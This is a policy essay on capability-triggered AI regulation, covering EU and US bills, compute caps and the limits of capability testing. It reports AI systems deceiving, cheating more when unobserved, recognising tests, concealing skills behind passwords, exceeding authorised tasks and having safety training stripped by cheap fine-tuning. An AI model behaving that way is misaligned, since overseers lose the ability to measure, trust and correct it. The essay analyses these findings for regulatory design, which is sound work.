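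By the estimates above, the presumption would apply to Llama 3.1 405B but not to DeepSeek-V3. The Commission could still classify DeepSeek-V3 under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of weights, the quality or size of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model it has missed.

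The Commission's July 2025 guidelines partly address the problem of later training. They count the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. They also suggest that a company that modifies somebody else's model should normally count as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Someone who used 1% of the original compute to teach a model to write exploits would fall well below this threshold.

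The definition of high-impact capabilities covers those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...", so the standard rises whenever the best models improve. Suppose a leading model can break into ordinary web browsers this year, and a small company releases a model with the same skill three years from now. If the leading models are far better by then, the small company's model would not match them and would fall outside the definition, even if many people still use software that it can break into. A rule based on a fixed test of the skill would still cover it.

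Once a model has systemic risk, its developer must test it, including by having people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. The Act sets no level of hacking or biological skill at which a developer has to stop. It leaves that to the Code of Practice, under which developers describe tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They agree to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

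The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers must also consider whether their model poses other risks. This duty is the most relevant to an ability nobody has thought of, but it is also the one where a regulator would find it hardest to show that a company did too little. Developers also define their own risk tiers, so two companies with equally dangerous models could set different thresholds, and only one might have to hold its model back.

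### "Exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit"

The United States had a capability-based definition before the AI Act became law. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to any large, widely applicable model that was trained on broad data and "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws, and evading human control through deception.

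That definition does not depend on what the developer intended. The order also covered models whose developers had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous ability. Under the EU's later ban on nudification apps, by contrast, good safeguards can make a system lawful. The difference is reasonable because the order mainly required companies to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. A government that wants to know which models are dangerous has no reason to exclude those with good safeguards.

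Because of the words "could be easily modified", testing a model only with its safety training intact was not enough. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. That modification was clearly easy, but the order did not define "easily". A modification that takes an expert team a month is hard for a lone criminal and easy for an intelligence agency, and an evaluator can't tell how much work a model would take to modify without trying it.

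The definition was also too vague to apply on its own, so the reporting duties covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until officials wrote technical conditions. The threshold was much lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a small specialised model may be more dangerous in one field than a large general one. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

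### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The phrase appeared again in September 2026, with far harsher consequences, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A second definition covers systems able "to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would prohibit any person or company from developing or deploying either kind. A new federal agency would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, whereas the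 one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence left open what should happen to one that already exists.

People who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

The summary doesn't specify a mental state for these offences. The penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, and in criminal law an attempt normally requires purpose. But a company can violate a ban without attempting to. If a statute with these penalties didn't specify a mental state, a court would probably apply the presumption from *Staples*, the converted rifle case, where the maximum sentence was ten years, half as long as the maximum here. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the accused knew what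 the system could do. The definition of superintelligence would work as a capability trigger, letting the agency order a model's destruction whatever its makers intended, while the prison terms would work more like an intent-based rule. That combination is defensible, but it would be better for Congress to write it into the statute than to leave it to the courts.

The ban's scope is also unclear. The summary does not specify which humans a system has to match, or how many fields make a broad range. Today's best models would probably qualify if compared with an average adult answering written questions, but they might not if compared with the best expert in each field. The second definition is even harder to test, because it would be unsafe to let a system try to overthrow a government.

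According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Evaluators could test for these more directly than for superintelligence itself, and a ban on precursors would apply before it is too late. But a model that can bluff at poker can deceive humans, so the definition needs a minimum level of capability to avoid covering many ordinary assistants.

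The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new agency had rules in place. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before release. Casar said the pause would not cover all AI systems. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants stronger safety rules, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

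### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Three other bills in Congress would regulate the most advanced models without banning them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* had described an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, that developers should write and publish safety plans, but the new bills go well beyond that.

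| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government can stop one | By blocking a model it finds dangerous | By refusing the approval needed for release | By blocking a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | Yes |

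The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text shows in detail how such a law can move from compute triggers to capability triggers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with a compute threshold, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also write a framework with risk thresholds, test whether each model "has a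 capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", and use the results to decide whether to release it or use it internally. As under the EU's Code, the company chooses the risk thresholds, although the regulator would set minimum requirements for the framework.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons help that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The word "foreseeable" brings back some of the uncertainty that a capability trigger is supposed to remove. A company could argue that nobody could have foreseen a surprising ability, but it could hardly argue this once its own tests had found the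 ability.

The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, to assess them continuously. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an organisation that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. Breaking an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful breach is a crime.

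This arrangement deals with unplanned capabilities better than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does. An order can restrict a model because of what it can do, without any inquiry into what its developer intended. The developer faces criminal punishment only if it wilfully ignores the order, and by then it can't claim that the capability surprised it.

The verifiers' standard is more doubtful. It accepts precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model is allowed to pose more danger than a less useful one with the same hacking skill. No test can reliably weigh benefits such as future medicines against harms such as an attack on the power grid. A capability threshold avoids that comparison, which is one reason to prefer it.

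Another weakness of the July text is that the regulator could raise the compute threshold but never lower it. When raising it, the regulator would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware is a good reason to raise the threshold, because more harmless models cross it every year. But better algorithms make dangerous abilities possible with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

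Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose announcement Targeted News Service carried on 3 December 2026, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise the Trump administration's current practice. In the summer, for example, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress reports that the company got permission for a broad launch in July. No statute had set out the requirements the model had to meet. A licence would at least give companies a process and published criteria, and unlike an emergency order, it would require the developer to act first.

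A rule that requires approval to release a model does not cover the time before release, when the developer may already be using it. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. During such a period, a model that can break into other computers may do harm inside the developer's own network, or thieves may steal its weights.

The SAFE AI Act would cover this stage. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and release, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. The bill also contains liability rules. Maloy is a Republican, which makes SAFE AI the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release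 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments".

Its most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require a company to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limit what it puts into developing new models. CAISI could also require a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on growth could catch an unlisted ability if it appeared alongside a broad improvement, as Mythos Preview's hacking skill did, but it would miss a single dangerous skill that emerged while most scores stayed flat.

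CAISI would need good measurements of progress to enforce such a limit. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems carry out AI research by themselves, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Whitesides. His office describes the bill as a response to a July appeal by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who wanted tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

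Most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about fourteenfold in 18 months.

### Small developers, and regulating companies instead of models

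People who build or adapt AI models on small budgets worry that rules written for the leading companies will also apply to them. Tests by outside specialists are expensive, and a start-up can't afford a compliance department. The July version of FRONTIER addresses this by adding a financial criterion to the compute criterion.

| Developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over the past three years | Spending on AI development over the same period | Main duties |
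|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | Any | Publish a report on each model and report critical incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also submit to continuous independent assessment |

One of the sponsors, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, said the spending test "allows smaller innovators to spend their time building new technologies". It probably would, because a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's very large model might count as a frontier developer on a literal reading, but it would escape the expensive duties.

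The revenue test is harder to justify. A developer has to meet both conditions to count as large, so a start-up that raised $3 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would not qualify, though its model could be as dangerous as any on the market. Removing the revenue condition would close this gap without burdening companies that are actually small.

Earlier proposals relied on compute alone. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. The act would have required every developer above a compute threshold to submit its systems to the Department of Energy for testing before release. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, traces FRONTIER's oversight rules to a 269-page discussion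 draft published about seven weeks earlier.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in 2025 and proposed that laws mainly regulate companies. Under their entity-based approach, a law would cover all the work of any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development. They argue that a training run is becoming a poor unit to regulate, now that developers combine many rounds of training and spend heavily on computing when people use the model. Many of the worst risks also come from how a company behaves, rather than from the properties of one finished model. For example, it may protect its weights badly or let a powerful model run its internal research without supervision.

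Entity-based regulation has an important advantage in dealing with unplanned capabilities. It applies before anyone knows what the next model will be able to do, and it covers all of a company's models, including any the developer thought too small to matter. An inspector could ask how the company searches for unexpected capabilities without waiting for a model to cross a compute or capability threshold.

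Spending predicts danger even less reliably than compute does. A small company might train a specialised model on viral genomes for a few million dollars, and a criminal group might adapt a model that somebody else has released. An entity-based law would cover neither of them. A large company may also produce dozens of harmless models, so even if spending replaced compute as the filter, the regulator would still need capability tests to decide which models to restrict. The FRONTIER bill combines the two filters and follows them with capability assessments, which seems a sensible compromise, apart from the revenue condition.

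### Capping compute before an ability appears

All of these laws apply only once a test shows that a model is dangerous, or at least somebody suspects that it is. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, think that waiting this long is too risky. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, and an international body would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

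The ban is far stricter than the thresholds in the AI Act or FRONTIER. Training GPT-3, which took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, would be legal under supervision. Nobody could lawfully train DeepSeek-V3, which took more than three times the limit, or Llama 3.1 405B, which took 38 times the limit. The ban forbids any run above the limit instead of using compute to decide which models to test, so it applies even if the finished model would have been harmless.

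MIRI's argument starts from the premise that developers are uncertain which abilities a training run will produce. If one of those abilities lets a model deceive its testers or escape its developer's control, a rule triggered by measured capability may apply too late, whereas a rule triggered by compute can apply before training begins. Inspectors can also enforce a compute rule by counting chips and monitoring data centres, without understanding how the model works.

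As algorithms improve, 10²⁴ FLOP would eventually be enough to build what the treaty is meant to prevent. The treaty therefore restricts research that would make training much more efficient, and allows the international body to lower the limits. The research restrictions are the most troubling part of the proposal. Inspectors can find chips, but a better training method can start as an idea on a whiteboard, and researchers often want such ideas for ordinary reasons like saving electricity.

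Whether the cap is justified depends mostly on how likely and how sudden the danger is. If a dangerous ability usually gives some warning, as hacking skill did, tests can catch it with much less disruption than a halt to nearly all advanced training. But tests are of little use if the first clear sign could be a model that people can't stop, and in that case the disruption from a cap looks acceptable. The evidence from Mythos Preview supports the first view for hacking, but it is less relevant to a model that hides what it can do.

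### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Leading developers already apply their own capability thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of risk it tracks. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began with a similar design. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, but it applied stronger protections because it could no longer rule that out. Reversing the burden of proof in this way is a good response to uncertain tests, and a law could do the same.

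Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research goes further, because it applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On 5 November 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR published an assessment based partly on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the difference. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from its current models.

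A threshold that counts expected ability can be met before the ability exists, which avoids the worst problem with measured thresholds. It suits abilities that follow a trend and can be forecast, but it can't help with an ability that nobody expects. It also gives the company a lot of discretion over when to declare the threshold met. METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the company could have declared the threshold met several months earlier. If a law used the same trigger, a regulator would have to see that evidence and be able to decide for itself whether the threshold had been met.

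OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour rather than its capabilities. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved the model's release, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer wants. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Such propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, can make it unfit to release even if it stays below every threshold for hacking and biology, so a law that measured only capabilities would let it through.

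OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The company lost weeks on a product that competitors were racing to match, which is better evidence of restraint than a published policy. But OpenAI was applying its own standards, and a rival with looser ones could have sold a similar model.

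## How capability tests miss what nobody looked for

Regulators using a capability trigger don't have to prove what a developer wanted, but the trigger works only if somebody tests for the dangerous ability and the test finds it. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it can also result from a poor prompt, an unsuitable test or the model's own behaviour.

### Abilities with no test

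Evaluators mostly test for dangers that somebody has already named. The EU's Code of Practice names four, and the lists in the American bills are similar. Suppose a model could identify the author of an anonymous complaint by comparing it with a few old emails, reliably enough that any employer or government could use it to find critics. The model could still do badly on every hacking and virology test, and its developer could truthfully report that it had crossed no threshold.

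*AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the European think tank CFG, compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. One example is ChatGPT, which gained a million users within five days of its release. Two researchers found that certain odd words made it produce nonsense. When they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it defined the word "distribute". The fault was harmless, but OpenAI's engineers would have had no reason to test that word.

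### Weak elicitation

An evaluation measures what a model did with a particular prompt, set of tools and amount of time, and users may later get better results by changing these. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 18% to 79% by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Anyone who had tested the model only without that phrase would have badly underestimated its ability to solve these problems.

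Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements of this kind in 2023, including better prompts, access to tools and extra training. Most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model below a threshold at release can therefore cross it a year later, even if its developer has changed nothing.

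Careful elicitation takes time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a model on a small set of tasks to choose suitable software for running it and to fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check whether it cheated and whether it had enough computing allowance. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. Customers of a popular model, by contrast, have many months and can copy one another's discoveries.

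No evaluator can try everything, so a law would do better to specify how much effort testers must make rather than require them to find the most a model can do. It could require, say, the equivalent of five specialists working for three months with $100,000 worth of computing. A regulator could check whether the developer had made that effort, although a better-funded attacker might still find capabilities the testers missed.

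### Tests that become too easy

Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models complete nearly all of it. The test then can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Even with the added tasks, it could only roughly estimate the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval was 5.3 to 66 hours because the test was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might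 soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR then built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach 270 hours a year later, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. To measure such a model in the same way, METR would need tasks that long and experts willing to spend nearly seven weeks on each.

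Difficult work is also often hard to score. A computer can check whether an exploit opens a locked file, but a person has to judge whether a research plan is good. The November report therefore included open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tests need human judges, who are slow and may disagree, so a regulator will tend to get clearer results for dangers that a computer can score than for dangers that it can't, such as manipulating people.

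Saturation matters only if the legal threshold is near or above the top of the test. If a law restricts models that can complete eight-hour hacking tasks, a model that completes every twelve-hour task has crossed the line. Saturation becomes a problem when the law has a second, higher threshold, or when a regulator needs to know how much more dangerous the next model is. In September 2026, Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained to comply with requests could run online influence campaigns. The score fell within the range that the company associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation, but the test appeared saturated.

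A threshold written in hours is also weak because time horizons are hard to measure precisely. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error as large as the typical difference between experts would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 20 hours could really be about 9 or 46. These measurements are therefore a better basis for a rule about how fast models improve than for one that applies at exactly 20 hours.

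### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently during a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives an example. In a simulated hospital with no pharmacist on duty, a machine was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Mythos 5 called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be before it decided to alert somebody.

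Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of one set of test conversations. Anthropic found such remarks significantly more often in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, than in earlier models. For its newest models, the company has published a stricter figure, the share of test conversations in which a model treats the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects these figures: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The 13% and the later figures measure different things, so they don't form a single trend.

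A model that notices it is being tested might still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic says Sonnet 5's awareness of being tested had only modest effects on its behaviour. The company also remained fairly confident in its tests of Mythos 5, partly because earlier models had behaved in real use much as the tests predicted. That argument is reasonable for a model that closely resembles its predecessors, but less reassuring if the model has an ability they lacked.

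For Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A small experiment suggests that models can behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. For the older Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, an evaluator who makes a test obvious will underestimate how often the newer model cheats.

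Cheating is a propensity, and so is most of what these figures describe. Capability tests have a different weakness, because a model might deliberately do worse than it can. There is less evidence of this outside experiments designed to provoke it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, although the same review found many cases of cheating. Further training can also bring out some hidden abilities. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to conceal a skill unless the user supplied a password, and found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover it in full. But an evaluator needs to know which skill to demonstrate, so the method won't help with an ability that nobody has thought of.

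### What a clean result can prove

Suppose evaluators give a model 300 opportunities to do something dangerous and it never does. If the model had a 1% chance of doing it each time, the probability of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the result rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. In general, the highest rate p compatible with n clean trials at that confidence level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and for large n, p is close to 3/n.

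| Clean trials | Highest compatible rate | Events in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below these limits, or zero. But people can use a popular model a million times in a day, and a developer would need about three million trials without an event to rule out a rate above one per million.

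If a model writes a working exploit in 1% of attempts, a criminal who asks 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one, and the failed attempts do little to reduce the harm it causes.

These estimates assume that the trials are independent, and they rarely are. METR found that on tasks taking an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. For those tasks, a second run gave almost no information beyond the first. If 300 trials consist of 50 tasks with six runs each, and the result depends entirely on the task, the evaluators have only 50 independent trials. The highest rate compatible with their results is then about 6%, or 60,000 events in a million uses.

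Test writers also tend to share ideas about what an attack looks like, so their tasks are more alike than one would expect from how many there are. In the extreme case, a model behaves well in all 300 trials because it has recognised every one as a test, and the results then give no information about ordinary use. The formula is also valid only if the trials are a fair sample of what users will ask, but attackers choose the requests most likely to work.

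### The system around the model

The danger in the warfarin case depends less on what the model knows about drugs than on whether the hospital lets a machine dispense them with nobody on duty. A test of the model alone would not reveal that. This is one reason Wang and colleagues want regulators to look beyond the model to every stage where the harm could be prevented. For the hospital, that could mean requiring a pharmacist to approve unusual doses.

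Components around a model can also hide its abilities from a test or give it new ones. Fable 5, for example, scores only about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, because its filters send those requests to that weaker model. A regulator who tested only Fable 5 would learn how well the product protects the public, but not what a thief would gain by stealing the weights. Conversely, a model that can only write text becomes more dangerous when a customer connects it to a payment system, which the developer may not have done in its tests.

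Tests of isolated tasks can exaggerate danger too. METR notes that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Model tests are still useful, but a law that relies on them also needs separate checks of the settings where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Better ways of searching

The most direct way to find dangers missing from a short list is to pay people to look without one. In open-ended red-teaming, skilled testers spend days or weeks trying to get a model to do anything harmful, and follow up whatever looks odd. This can find abilities that no benchmark covers, such as unmasking anonymous writers, if a tester thinks to try them. The method is hard to scale. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations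 useful, so for now people have to come up with most of the ideas.

Monitoring after release draws on far more people than testing does. CFG quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that developers can't discover some of a model's abilities until a million people are using it. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses would almost certainly not appear in 300 trials, but would occur about ten times a day in a service with a million daily uses. Somebody still has to notice it among the other conversations, and reading those conversations intrudes on users' privacy. Monitoring also comes too late for the first victims, and a developer can't monitor copies that people run on their own computers.

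Developers can get an earlier warning by testing copies of the model saved during training, which lets them watch an ability grow. Anthropic did this with a version of Mythos 5 and found that signs of the model considering how its work would be graded became more common as training went on. A company that tests only the finished model finds out about an ability after it has paid for the whole training run and promised customers a date. Frequent tests are good at catching steady growth in a known skill, but they are no better than a final test at finding a skill that nobody thought to test for.

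Safety margins deal with measurement errors. Suppose a regulator wants developers to act before a model can complete 40-hour hacking tasks. If hacking ability doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon (measured largely on software tasks) does, and developers tested at that interval, they would have to act when a model could complete 20-hour tasks. If later elicitation could double the result again, they would have to act at 10 hours. Such a rule would restrict some models that are not yet dangerous, and the people who would have used them would lose the benefits.

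A margin is most useful in close cases. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A law with a margin could treat such a model as if it had crossed the threshold, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

Outside evaluators address a different problem: the developer chooses what to test and what to publish. Kearns cites research showing that selective reporting of companies' results had distorted comparisons on a popular leaderboard. Evaluators who can only send prompts to a finished product will miss some of what the company knows, so deep access matters. For its review of GPT-5, METR used AI to read the model's reasoning and had OpenAI answer a checklist about anything that might make the results misleading.

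Even deep access is limited when it depends on the company's consent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published report, and that METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on what was missing. This is fairly honest, since readers at least know how much they have to take on trust. But METR also says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's could confidently choose between them, so a regulator with a legal right to the same evidence would face the same uncertainty.

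According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies power to verify what the companies say. Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluations.

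If developers only have to report what they find, they can avoid having anything to report by not looking. A duty to search would require them to look for abilities beyond the standard list, spend a minimum amount of expert time on it, and record what they tried. An inspector could then criticise a poor search even if it had found nothing. Under a reporting duty alone, the inspector couldn't tell whether a company with no findings had searched hard or not at all. Since no search is guaranteed to succeed, regulators should judge compliance by effort. A company that searched carefully would comply even if it missed something, but an afternoon's search would not be enough.

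### Penalties for finding something

Rules against wilful blindness catch some companies that avoid learning about a danger, but they leave a financial incentive to skip testing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a thorough test will reveal an ability that delays its product, and that the delay would cost $200 million. The test then has an expected cost of $20 million, plus the testers' fees. Suppose also that if developers skip the test, the regulator discovers one such ability in twenty and imposes a fine of $50 million. The expected fine is 0.1 × 0.05 × $50 million, or $250,000. On these figures, the fine would have to be more than $4 billion for testing to be cheaper.

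If the law also punishes a developer because its model has a dangerous ability, developers have even less reason to test, because the test produces the evidence against them. A safe harbour, which is a legal promise not to penalise someone who meets certain conditions, could protect a developer that tests thoroughly, reports a dangerous ability promptly and restricts access to it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered polluters a bargain like this since 1995. If a company discovers a violation through its own audit, discloses it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60, the agency can waive the punitive part of the fine. It can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules, and the policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. The requirement that discovery be voluntary would fit AI badly, because it excludes violations that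 a company finds through legally required monitoring. If an AI statute copied that condition and also imposed a duty to search, developers would have no protection for violations they found through the required search.

The promise should protect the developer from penalties for the model having the ability, and for releasing the model before anyone knew about the ability. It should not let the developer keep selling the model unchanged. It should also depend on the quality of the search. Otherwise, a developer could run a weak test, report the mild result and claim protection when something worse was found.

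Independent researchers need protection as well. Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get harmful output, and a researcher who breaks them may lose access or face a lawsuit. In 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. Companies might reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers. Registration or review by a university would exclude some of these criminals, but also the amateurs who often find the strangest faults.

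A safe harbour spares a developer the fine but not the delay, which costs $200 million. A company with a rival close behind it would still have reason to test lightly, so the safe harbour works best when both companies are also required to search for unplanned capabilities.

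## Rules triggered by harm: incident reports and liability

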